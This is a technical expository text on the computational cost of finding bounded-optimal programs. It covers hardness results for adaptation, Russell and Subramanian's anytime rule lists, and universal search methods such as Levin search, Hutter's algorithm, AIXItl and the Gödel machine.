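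Finding a suitable architecture is NP-hard for all three theories. The proofs start from a puzzle called Exact Cover by 3-Sets, where the goal is to choose triples from a given list so that every item in a collection appears in exactly one chosen triple. For the items 1 to 6 and the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the answer is {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. No fast method solves every such puzzle unless P = NP. Rich and colleagues translate each puzzle into an adaptation problem that has a solution exactly when the puzzle does.

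They also prove that adaptation is easy for classically rational architectures, which always choose the action with the highest expected utility. A short, fixed program can do this by going through every combination of actions and possible situations. Evolution would only have to supply that program, so these slow architectures are easy to find, unlike the fast ones.

### Who pays for the running time?

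The contrast is less striking given that Rich and colleagues set the cost of every architecture to zero except in the resource-rational case. The classical program can therefore search for any length of time without penalty. It is comparable to the exhaustive chess program, which is easy to write but runs out of time in every game.

A fairer comparison would give all the architectures the same deadline. The exhaustive program would miss it in any large environment, so the designer would need to find a faster one. The theorem about classical architectures therefore shows that a program can be easy to find when its running time is ignored, not that perfect rationality requires less computation overall. Rich and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves the hard computation to the agent.

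The fast architectures are also hard to design because, like the sandwich machine with one recipe, they must often respond in the same way to situations that call for different actions. By definition, a toolbox must ignore all but a few bits of each representation, and a modular mind can't have a module for every few situations because the number of modules is capped. Without these limits, if each situation called for one action, a designer could use the list of situations in the input to find and record the action with the best average score for each representation. Compiling this table would take polynomial time, and looking up an entry would be quick.

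These restrictions are not arbitrary, because no brain has room for a complete table of everything that might happen to it. They also explain why it matters little whether the searcher is a designer or evolution. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) builds on a model by Maria Otworowska and colleagues and reaches the same conclusion for natural selection, learning, cultural change or any mixture of them.

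That model represents each heuristic as a short list of rules, such as "if the person smiles, trust them", followed by a default action. The agent follows the first rule that applies. Another such list selects which heuristic to use. With 20 features that may be present or absent and 10 actions, there are 400 possible rules and about 10^14 possible heuristics with five rules and a default. Theorems are still needed to show that the search is hard, because some problems with an enormous number of candidates, such as sorting, are easy. According to the 2019 paper, adaptation stays intractable when the toolbox only has to be minimally successful, and when it evolves together with its environment.

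Evolution's randomness and lack of a goal don't exempt it from the hardness results, since most complexity theorists believe that fast randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems either. Evolution may still have succeeded through luck, or because its environments were easy to adapt to. Hardness theorems rule out a process that succeeds quickly in every environment, but our ancestors had to adapt to only one history of environments. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" to both thinking and evolution, but add that this isn't yet an explanation, because nobody has said which features of the world make adaptation easy.

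### Spreading a one-off cost over many decisions

Moving a cost from the agent to its designer can still be worthwhile, because the designer pays it only once. Let D be the cost of finding a program, r the cost of running it for one decision, and q the cost of working out a decision from scratch. Over N decisions, the average cost with the program is

D/N + r

so the search pays for itself when N is greater than D/(q − r).

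Suppose the search takes 1,000 hours of computing, the resulting program makes each decision in a hundredth of a second, and working out a decision from scratch takes ten seconds. After about 360,000 decisions, the program has saved as much computing time as the search took. A single agent that makes one decision a minute reaches that number in about eight months, while 1,000 copies reach it in six hours.

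If an exponential search takes 40 billion years, like the 2^100 test runs of the cart's controller, and the resulting program saves one second per decision, it must make about 1.3 × 10^18 decisions to save as much time as the search took. Eight billion people who each used it to make one decision a second would reach that number in five years. Dividing the search time among more decisions lowers the average per decision, but nobody can make the first one until the search finishes.

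Each extra bit in the exponent doubles the computation required for the search, so with ten more bits, about a thousand times as many decisions are needed to justify it. The program must also stay useful long enough to make those decisions. If the environment changes after a million decisions and the designer has to start again, the benefit from those million decisions must justify the whole search.

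There is also a limit to what a one-off search can achieve. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) distinguish two meanings of the claim that evolution did the computing in advance. Evolution might have determined which function the mind should compute. If that function is NP-hard, the mind still can't compute it quickly for every input, no matter how long evolution took to choose it. Alternatively, evolution might have stored the answer to every input. This would remove the difficulty, but people can understand sentences and sort objects that nobody has met before, and no finite store can cover unlimited new cases.

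Suppose that for each input length, a polynomial-size circuit solved satisfiability, however hard that circuit was to find. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that every question built from a fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for every" steps would then reduce to the two-step form Σ₂ᵖ. Complexity theorists think this very unlikely. If they are right, even unlimited design work can't produce small, fast programs for NP-hard decision problems.

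A one-off search is therefore worthwhile when a good program is hard to find but easy to run. For example, finding a single recipe that pleases everybody may take a very long time with 100 ingredients, but the sandwich machine can then follow it in seconds.

### Learning a program from human behaviour

Machine learning is also a search for a program, and developers hope to run that search only once. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claimed to have formally proved that one version of this search is intractable, so that nobody can feasibly create a system with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data. Guerzhoy summarizes and disputes their argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024).

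Their problem, AI-by-Learning, gives the learner samples from a distribution 𝒟 of situations and human responses, together with a size limit K. In each situation s, some set B_s of the possible behaviours B counts as acceptable. With a reasonable probability, the learner must produce a program A of length at most K such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 5 of 100 behaviours are acceptable, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The claimed impossibility is stronger because this is a very low standard for human-like behaviour.

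The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, whose hardness comes from Hirahara's work on learning small programs. Samples pair inputs with yes-or-no labels. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to decide which. A learner that always met the AI-by-Learning standard would solve this problem, because the program it produced would beat a coin flip only if a good program existed.

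Guerzhoy objects that 𝒟 changes meaning between the informal argument, where it describes how people behave, and the proof, where it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A learner might succeed on human behaviour and fail on other distributions, such as one whose labels come from a cryptographic function. The proof therefore shows that no learner succeeds on every distribution, which researchers already roughly knew.

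To show that the argument is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would prove that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks had learned to do it by 2012. The same argument would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mistake is like calling one particular formula hard to satisfy because satisfiability is NP-complete, when that formula might be of a type that is easy to solve.

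Human behaviour includes some unlearnable tasks, because people can carry out complicated algorithms, but this alone does not repair the proof. Guerzhoy gives the example of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key. Nobody could learn to predict the output without the key, but little follows from this about learning human behaviour in general. If the data include the person's written working, or the code for the algorithm, the task may become easy. A repaired proof would also have to account for real learning methods favouring some kinds of pattern over others, as image networks favour the structure of photographs.

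Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible, and the objection doesn't refute the result about arbitrary distributions. That result is directly relevant to program search because a general method for finding bounded-optimal programs would have to work in whatever environment the designer described. But it doesn't settle whether the search is hard in one particular environment. Similarly, the theorems about evolution don't show that our ancestors faced a hard case of the adaptation problem. Showing that would require a mathematical description of the world they lived in.

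## Restricted machines for which the optimal program can be computed

Some machines are simple enough that a designer can quickly find the best program and prove it optimal. Russell and Subramanian described one in 1995. Its programs are ordered lists of ready-made decision rules, and the designer knows in advance how long each rule takes and how good its answers are.

### A machine that runs rules in order

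The machine's work comes in separate episodes. For a mail sorter, an episode starts when a letter arrives and ends when the machine sends it to a bin. Each letter comes at random from the same distribution, whatever happened to the last one, so a program that does better per letter on average also does better overall.

Each rule examines the percept from the start of the episode and recommends an action. Rule r_i has a run time t_i and a quality q_i, which is the expected reward for taking its recommended action at the start of the episode. The machine runs the rules in the listed order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, it takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished. It can't choose its next rule based on what earlier rules recommended.

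If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second carries a penalty of c, the best program is the single rule with the highest q_i − c·t_i. Running another rule would only add to the penalty, because the machine acts on one recommendation.

Russell and Subramanian use an example with three rules, written as (quality, seconds): r₁ = (0.2, 2), r₂ = (0.5, 5) and r₃ = (0.7, 7). With a deadline of six seconds, the best program is r₂. If each second instead reduces the value by 0.05, the best program is r₃, with a net value of 0.35. One pass through the list of rules finds the best program and proves that it is the best.

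### When the deadline is random

A mail sorter doesn't know when the next letter will arrive. Russell and Subramanian assume that the designer knows the probability distribution of the deadline, and that a signal called a herald alerts the machine when the deadline arrives, so it can act immediately on its best answer so far. It can then make sense to run a quick rule before a slow one, so that the machine has an answer if the deadline arrives before the slow rule finishes.

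Let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t. If the i-th rule on the list finishes at time T_i, and Q_i is the best quality among the first i rules, the value of a list of m rules is

V = Σ Q_i · [P(T_{i+1}) − P(T_i)], for i = 1 to m

where P(T_{m+1}) counts as 1. Each term is the quality in hand multiplied by the probability that the machine acts on it.

In the example, the deadline is equally likely to be at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. The list r₁r₂r₃ produces no answer for the first 2 seconds, then has an answer of quality 0.2 until 7 seconds, and one of quality 0.5 after that. Rule r₃ would finish at 14 seconds, past the latest possible deadline. The value of the list is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

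| Program | Answers ready before 10 seconds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.2 at 2 s | 0.16 |
| r₂ | 0.5 at 5 s | 0.25 |
| r₃ | 0.7 at 7 s | 0.21 |
| r₁r₂ | 0.2 at 2 s, 0.5 at 7 s | 0.25 |
| r₁r₃ | 0.2 at 2 s, 0.7 at 9 s | 0.21 |
| r₂r₃ | 0.5 at 5 s | 0.25 |
| r₁r₂r₃ | 0.2 at 2 s, 0.5 at 7 s | 0.25 |

Four programs tie for the best value. In two of them r₃ makes no difference, because it never finishes. r₂ and r₁r₂ tie because each rule's quality is exactly a tenth of its run time. Putting r₁ first makes an answer of quality 0.2 available for five seconds but delays an answer of quality 0.5 by two seconds, and these effects cancel. If r₁ took only one second, r₁r₂ would be worth 0.30, and no single rule would be worth more than 0.25.

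### Finding the best list without trying them all

Three rules can form 15 different lists without repeats, but the table needs only seven because Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal list has its rules in increasing order of quality. Suppose a list runs a worse rule straight after a better one. The machine already has a better answer, so the worse rule only delays any rules after it. Removing it never lowers the list's value, and the designer can repeat this until the list is in order.

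Once the order is fixed, the designer only has to decide which rules to include, which leaves 2^n candidate lists for n rules, counting the empty list. Forty rules can form about 2 × 10^48 lists, of which about a trillion follow the fixed order.

Dynamic programming, a method that builds the solution from a table of smaller solutions, avoids trying all of these. Number the rules in order of quality, and let S(i, t) be the highest value of any list that ends with rule i finishing at time t. Then

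S(i, t) = max over k < i of [S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k)(1 − P(t))]

with k = 0 standing for no earlier rule, so that q₀ and S(0, t) are both zero. The formula works because finishing rule i at time t raises the quality in hand from q_k to q_i, and this matters only if the deadline hasn't yet arrived. In the example, r₁ finishes at 2 seconds with a value of 0.16. Following it with r₂ adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25.

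Adding a better rule to the end of a list never lowers the list's value, because the herald lets the machine return an earlier answer. Some optimal list therefore ends with the highest-quality rule. The designer can read the best value from that rule's row of the table.

Filling in the table takes O(n²L) time, where L is the total run time of all the rules. For 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3, … and 40 seconds, L is 820 and n²L is about 1.3 million. The method becomes slow if the designer measures time in very small units. If the same run times are measured in microseconds, n²L rises to about 1.3 trillion. Russell and Subramanian note that standard rounding methods give nearly optimal lists in polynomial time.

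They had no proof that finding an exactly optimal list is NP-hard, but they report a different kind of lower bound, which John Binder showed in 1994. An algorithm that can learn about the deadline only by asking an oracle for P(t) at one time after another needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. An example with 30 rules, whose run times are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, suggests why. Different lists of these rules can finish at more than a billion different times, and their values depend on P at those times. The bound is on the number of queries, so it holds whether or not P equals NP, but it doesn't apply to a designer who has a formula for the distribution.

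For some common distributions, a formula removes the dependence on L:

| Deadline distribution | Time to find an optimal list |
|---|---|
| Any, using the table above | O(n²L) |
| Uniform, over an interval longer than L | O(n²) |
| Uniform, over a shorter interval | O(n³) |
| Exponential | O(n²) |

With a uniform deadline, the chance that the deadline arrives while a rule is running depends on how long the rule takes, not on when it starts, so the algorithm doesn't need to track the time. With an exponential deadline, the risk in the next second is the same however long the machine has been running, so after each rule the designer faces the same kind of problem with fewer rules left.

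### A dispute about short intervals

Delhay, Dauchet and colleagues (1999), in *Maximization of the Average Quality of Anytime Contract Algorithms*, studied essentially the same problem with a uniform deadline. They agree that it can be solved in quadratic time when the interval is long, but claim that it is NP-hard otherwise. Unless P = NP, the NP-hardness claim and Russell and Subramanian's O(n³) algorithm can't both be correct.

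The algorithm does appear to be correct. The apparent difficulty is that the rules on a list must fit into the interval, as items must fit into a knapsack. Suppose the interval lasts D seconds and the designer uses the formula for long intervals anyway. Adding a rule of quality q to the end of a list whose best quality is q′ changes the formula's result by

(q − q′) · (1 − T/D)

where T is the total run time including the new rule. If T is greater than D, the change is negative for any better rule, so the formula penalises lists that are too long. The designer can maximise it over all lists, and the winner will fit, or will fit once the designer removes any final rules that add nothing.

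That maximisation is easy once the designer chooses the final rule, with quality q_m. Each second spent with an answer of quality q_i loses q_m − q_i compared with having the final answer from the start. The loss while a rule runs depends only on that rule's run time and the quality of the rule before it, so finding the best list is like finding the shortest route through a network. This takes O(n²) time for each of the n possible final rules.

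Delhay (2000) repeats the hardness claim in *Contribution à l'algorithmique anytime* but also reports experiments suggesting that very short programs do well. The experiments used quality curves of varying curvature, each approximated by 50 steps. The best program with a single run fell short of the optimum by up to 12.3%, and the best with two runs fell short by at most 2.75%.

### The simulated mail sorter

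Russell and Subramanian tested their method on a simulated machine that sorts letters by postcode. The machine earned 1 for putting a letter in the correct bin, nothing for putting it in the wrong bin, and something in between for rejecting it, which took no time. The designer could choose from 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for t seconds read a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of the postcodes correctly.

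They compared the optimal list with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which were to use the network that would finish in time for 50% or 90% of letters. All the programs could reject a letter if no network had finished. The optimal list and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the list was about 7% better, with no extra hardware. In a second test, they changed how much the gap between letters varied but kept its average at 20 seconds. As the variability increased, the list's performance hardly changed and its advantage grew.

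These figures depend on the assumed accuracy curve, which flattens quickly. A six-second network is already 99.5% accurate, so most of the 40 networks barely improve on it. The simulation illustrates how a list can help, but the 7% is not an estimate of how much a real sorting office would gain.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Exact optimality depends on the details of the machine, and a small change in a rule's speed can change which list is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine made k times faster. Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

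V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

An average-case version compares expected values, and another version gives the machine k times more memory instead of more speed.

The definition speeds up the machine because it wouldn't make sense to give k times longer to programs that control when they stop and whose rewards depend on when they act.

Ordinary algorithm analysis is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality. Suppose a correct answer earns less the later it comes, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Russell and Subramanian show that a program is then asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when it is classically optimal, meaning that on large inputs its worst-case running time is at most a constant multiple of any competing program's. The constant factor is allowed because making the machine k times faster cancels a factor of k in running time.

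Merge sort, for example, matches the N log N lower bound for comparison sorts up to a constant factor, which certifies that it is asymptotically bounded-optimal among them. The equivalence also means that some tasks, such as computing the functions in Blum's speedup theorem, have no asymptotically bounded-optimal program when program memory is unlimited.

### One program for every deadline

A designer may not know how urgent the task will be. Russell and Subramanian show how to build a universal program, which is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a family of tasks that differ only in how the reward depends on time. The program runs programs designed for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8, … time units, one after another.

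With the three rules above and a unit of one second, no rule finishes by the first deadline, at 1 second. The best program for the deadlines at 2 and 4 seconds is r₁, and for 8 seconds it is r₃. The universal program therefore begins r₁r₁r₃. On a machine four times faster, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, r₁r₂ reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7 seconds, so the universal program on the faster machine is at least as good at every moment.

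The values show how much of this comes from the faster machine:

| Program | Original machine | Four times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Best program for this machine and deadline | 0.25 | 0.58 |

On equal hardware the universal program is worse in both cases, although on the faster machine the difference is small.

The factor of four comes from doubling the run lengths. If the deadline arrives just before the 8-second run ends, the program has used almost 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, and its best answer comes from the 4-second run. The ratio approaches 4 as the runs get longer. No other schedule guarantees a lower ratio, and *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve 4.

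Information about the deadline can reduce the ratio. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) considers schedules whose ratio never exceeds 4, even if the information is wrong. With a correct prediction of the exact deadline, the ratio can fall to 2, but any schedule that achieves this can have a ratio of almost 4 if the prediction is off by a tiny amount. Given the correct probability distribution of the deadline, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a schedule whose ratio of average available time to average useful run length is at most 4 ln 2 (about 2.77) plus an arbitrarily small amount. For some distributions, no schedule with the same worst-case guarantee does better than 4 ln 2.

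The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. If the deadline is random, a signal from a herald is enough. If time has a fixed cost, there is no such signal, so the designer has to supply a target quality at which the program stops. Setting that target requires knowing what the best program for that cost would achieve.

The construction also assumes that the designer already has a good program for each fixed deadline. If those programs themselves need a machine up to k times faster to match their rivals, the universal program may need one 4k times faster. It spares the designer from having to know the deadline, but the search for the component programs remains. (Levin and Hutter's universal search methods address that part of the problem.)

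### Why the method doesn't extend to richer programs

In the proofs, each rule is a black box with two known numbers, so the value of a program depends only on when its rules finish and how good they are. This is why a table with a modest number of entries can cover every list.

If a slow rule could reuse the work of a quick one, its quality would depend on which rules had already run. With 40 rules, there could be a different quality value for each of about a trillion combinations. Russell and Subramanian leave this case for future work.

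If the program could choose its next rule after seeing an answer, it would resemble the robot that Conitzer and Sandholm described, which chooses its next test based on earlier results, a problem that is PSPACE-hard in general. *Trading Plan Cost for Timeliness in Situated Temporal Planning* studies a similar difficulty for an agent whose bus may leave while it is still planning the journey. When the deadlines and costs of its possible plans are uncertain, finding the division of its planning time that minimises expected cost is also PSPACE-hard.

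The proofs also take the rules as given, so a list can be the best arrangement of 40 networks even if someone could train a much better five-second network. Finding the best network that runs in five seconds is another search, over a far larger set of programs. Russell and Subramanian bound the loss when a learning algorithm supplies the rules, but only for kinds of rules that an algorithm can learn reliably.

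They acknowledge that their agents are very simple and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve in a larger space of programs. They expect learning to play a large part in finding good designs, and hope that asymptotic bounded optimality will let designers build complex agents from simpler parts. Das, a computer scientist who also considers bounded optimality the right goal for agent design, argues that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent will typically be impossible, even when the designer knows which problems to expect, because the design problem is itself intractable.

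## Universal search methods and the size of their constants

In a universal search method, the designer writes one fixed program that searches through all other programs while it works on the problem, so the designer doesn't have to find a good one in advance. A theorem guarantees that this program will be almost as fast as the best of the others, apart from a constant that depends on the length of the best program or of a proof about it. For most useful programs, this constant exceeds the number of steps any computer could ever take.

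### Levin search

A designer may have two ways of searching a tree of possibilities and not know which one suits the problem. The wrong choice can slow the search by a factor of 10,000 or more, according to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. Running both side by side and stopping when one finishes takes at most twice as long as the better method alone.

In 1973 Leonid Levin extended this idea to all programs. Levin search runs every program at once and gives a program of length l bits a share 2^−l of the computing time. The programs belong to a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it, and it stops at the first correct one. If some program p of length l(p) would solve the problem in T steps, including the check, Levin search solves it in at most

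2^l(p) · T

steps, because p is one of the programs it runs.

On an ordinary computer the programs have to take turns. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version that starts with a budget of t = 2 steps, runs each program of length l ≤ log₂ t bits for t · 2^−l steps, then doubles t and starts again.

For example, suppose the problem is to find a factor of 8,051 in a toy language with four programs. Program 0 counts upwards forever. Program 10 tries 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors, and would need 82 steps. Program 110 rounds the square root of 8,051 up to 90, calculates that 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7², and returns 90 − 7 = 83. This takes four steps, including the check. Program 111 prints 7, which fails the check. The table gives the number of steps each program runs.

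| Budget t | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 | Program 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 (wrong answer) |
| 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 (finds 83) | – |

The search takes 56 steps to find what program 110 finds in 4.

The factor 2^l depends on the program's length in bits, l, and not on the size of the input. If some algorithm finds satisfying assignments for formulas in polynomial time, for example, then Levin search does too, and a programmer could write Levin search today without knowing that algorithm. But each extra bit of program length doubles the factor. It is about a trillion for a program of 40 bits and about 10^301 for one of 1,000 bits, which is about two lines of text.

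Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, agrees that this notion of optimality ignores constant factors, but doubts that they have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees but can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so Levin thinks they must contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. Such a method would need a programming language that wastes hardly any bits. Levin also asks whether every algorithm for a problem such as colouring graphs with three colours can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of graphs, a question that was open in 2022.

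The argument from human brains is only suggestive, because people start with much inherited and taught knowledge, which may leave them with much shorter programs to find.

### When answers are slow to check

If the designer has a list of episodes and a target value θ, they can quickly check whether a candidate program reaches θ, and Levin search will find one that does if it exists. Levin search can't certify that a program is optimal, because there is no comparable check for optimality.

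Universal search also doesn't suit an agent that has to learn during a single life. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that testing one way of behaving could take the agent's whole life, leaving no time to test a second.

Checking answers can be a bottleneck even in a simple calculation. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the example of a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds the value of its right-hand neighbour to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The task is to find the value of one cell after 1,024 steps. Simulating the row takes 524,800 updates. A short program can find the value with one addition, because 1,024 is a power of 2, and after 2^n steps a cell's value is the sum of its starting value and that of the cell 2^n places to the right. But if the search checks answers by simulating the row, it still needs 524,800 updates. A proof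 that the shortcut always works would make this check unnecessary.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, uses proofs in this way. The designer supplies a program p* that computes the right function, however slowly. Given an input x, Hutter's algorithm runs three processes side by side:

- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system in order of length. When a proof shows that some program p computes the same function as p*, and that a formula t_p is an upper limit on p's running time, A adds the pair to a list.
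- Process B gets another 10%. It calculates t_p(x) for every pair on the list, with time shares of 2^−(l(p) + l(t_p)), and records which program has the lowest limit so far.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit for 1 step, then starts afresh with 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, switching whenever B finds a program with a lower limit. Until then it runs p* itself. When a program finishes, C prints the answer and everything stops.

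C only ever runs programs with a proof of correctness, so nobody has to check the answer. For every such program p, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p) + c_p

where time(t_p) is the time it takes to calculate t_p(x), and d_p and c_p don't depend on x.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Since the runs double in length, the first run long enough for p to finish lasts at most 2·t_p(x) steps, and all the runs together last less than 4·t_p(x). C gets four-fifths of the computing time, so its runs take less than 4·t_p(x)/0.8 = 5·t_p(x) steps of total time.

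The constant c_p comes from process A. Suppose the shortest suitable proof about p is L bits long. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of up to L bits, and checking whether one of them is a valid proof takes on the order of L² steps. A has only a tenth of the time, so it may take 10 · 2^(L+1) · L² steps, up to a constant, before p joins the list. By then C may be in the middle of a long run of a slower program, and waiting for the next run can multiply the delay by four. The result is

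c_p = 40 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²)

and the same reasoning applied to process B gives d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)).

For a 1,000-bit proof, 2^(L+1) is about 2 × 10^301, and multiplying by 40 and by L² gives a c_p of about 10^309. Process A cannot avoid most of this because it has to go through about 10^301 shorter strings before it reaches the proof. A computer running a trillion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10^29 steps.

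On any input that p* can handle in a reasonable time, the algorithm will therefore almost always just run p*, taking up to five times as long as running p* directly.

Hutter's example was matrix multiplication, with the schoolbook method as p*. In 2002 nobody knew whether a method taking about n² log n operations existed. In 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent is 9/4, which rules out such a method for programs that use only arithmetic. So Hutter's algorithm, if its formal system is strong enough, has had an exponent of at most 9/4 since 2002. If the proof that process A has to find fills one megabyte, c_p has about 2.4 million digits. The algorithm would then become faster than the schoolbook method once the number of rows in the matrices has about 800,000 digits.

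An agent that faces many inputs has to incur c_p only once, because process A doesn't depend on x and can keep its list. But this makes no practical difference with D = 10^309 in the earlier formula for spreading a search's computation over many decisions.

### Why Blum's theorem doesn't apply

Hutter's result is consistent with Blum's speedup theorem, under which some functions have no fastest program, because Hutter's speed guarantee covers only programs that the formal system can prove correct. Take one of Blum's functions with an exponential speedup. Hutter's algorithm computes this function, so some other program must be exponentially faster than Hutter's algorithm on all but finitely many inputs. If the formal system contained a proof that this program was correct, process A would eventually find it, and Hutter's algorithm would be slower only by a constant factor and an additive constant.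 The proof therefore cannot exist, and beyond a certain point the formal system cannot prove that Blum's faster programs compute the right function.

The restriction also affects Hutter's algorithm. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the formal system can't prove the algorithm equivalent to p*. Such a proof would let the system prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Hutter's correctness argument is sound, but it has to be made outside the system.

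A larger limitation for agent design is that the algorithm always computes the same function as p*. If p* is the exhaustive chess program, the algorithm searches only for faster ways to find perfect moves. A bounded-optimal player may do better with a different function.

### AIXItl

Hutter's agent AIXItl allows for this by comparing programs that behave differently. The designer chooses a maximum program length l, a maximum time t per step and a maximum proof length. AIXItl is meant to do at least as well as any agent program within those limits.

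Comparing the candidates is difficult because AIXI's own measure, expected reward over all the environments it considers, is uncomputable. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter instead has each program output an action and an estimate of its expected future reward at every step. A program qualifies only if there is a proof, within the chosen length, that its estimate never exceeds the true expected reward, whatever has happened so far.

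Before it starts, AIXItl searches all possible proofs and keeps the programs that qualify. At every step it runs each one for time t, sets the estimate to zero for any that hasn't finished, and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Its estimate is therefore always at least as high as any qualifying program's.

There are up to about 2^l programs to run, so each step takes time of order t · 2^l. If each program runs for a millisecond, a step takes about 17 minutes with 20-bit programs and about 40 billion billion years with 100-bit programs. The preparation takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

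The guarantee has other gaps. A program may choose excellent actions but be unable to justify a high estimate, or its estimates may be reliable but have no short proof of their reliability. AIXItl may also switch programs at any step, so one program may have to continue a strategy that another began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's game of chess.

AIXItl is not a candidate for the bounded-optimal program on its machine, because it needs a machine about 2^l times faster than the one competing programs use. Asymptotic bounded optimality allows a faster machine, but only by a factor that stays fixed as problems grow. AIXItl's factor stays fixed only if l does. For programs that fill the chess computer's 8 megabytes, l is 2^26 bits, so the factor would be about 2^(2^26).

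### The Gödel machine

Levin search, Hutter's algorithm and AIXItl all leave their own search procedure unchanged, however slow it is. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite it. The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

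expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of continuing to search

When it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The definition of V leaves out the designer's work, but a Gödel machine does that work itself while it runs, so its utility function counts the time the search takes. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that starts with AIXItl in an environment where pressing a lever brings a reward. A short proof may show that the machine should abandon AIXItl's long preparation and start pressing the lever.

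Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is globally optimal. The option of continuing to search includes every rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine switches only when the new code is better than waiting for any of them.

A rewrite can be globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense and still leave the machine far from bounded-optimal. Suppose a machine runs for 100 days and earns 1 point a day. After ten days it proves that a rewrite would earn 2 points a day but end the search. The best program for the machine would earn 10 points a day, but the current searcher wouldn't find the proof until day 95. Switching now earns 180 points over the remaining 90 days, while waiting earns 85 + 50 = 135, so the rewrite is globally optimal. The machine earns 190 points in all, whereas a bounded-optimal program would have earned 1,000.

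The result also depends on the axioms. If they misdescribe the environment, a provably good rewrite may be harmful. If they are inconsistent, the searcher can prove anything, including that a useless rewrite is an improvement. Even with true axioms, the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it can never prove any. He replies that people can't do much without a proof either, but programmers often adopt a change because it passes their tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system named after Schmidhuber's, does the same.

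The theorem also does not limit the time needed to find the first rewrite. The initial proof searcher is a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs. It can find a long, repetitive proof fairly quickly if a short program generates it, but the factor 2^l still applies. Later rewrites may greatly reduce this factor, but the original searcher has to find the first one.

### What the constants measure

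One objection is that this kind of optimality is empty on a real machine. A Levin search with a total budget of 10^30 steps gives a 100-bit program less than one step. The guarantee still holds, but it places no useful limit on how badly the search does compared with any longer program. According to Schmidhuber, the slowdowns of Levin's and Hutter's methods are typically far more than 10^1000. Hutter describes the 2002 paper as a warning about O-notation, which hides such constants, and suspects that searching for asymptotically fastest programs usually leads to programs that are slow at practical problem sizes.

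Hutter concedes that AIXItl moves the problem of artificial intelligence to a different level, but considers it an achievement to have reduced the problem to "(mere) computational questions". The constants support this defence to some extent, because each exponent is the length in bits of a program or proof that the designer doesn't yet have. A designer could make the constant tiny by adding to the language a single instruction that performs the whole task, but would first need to know the program.

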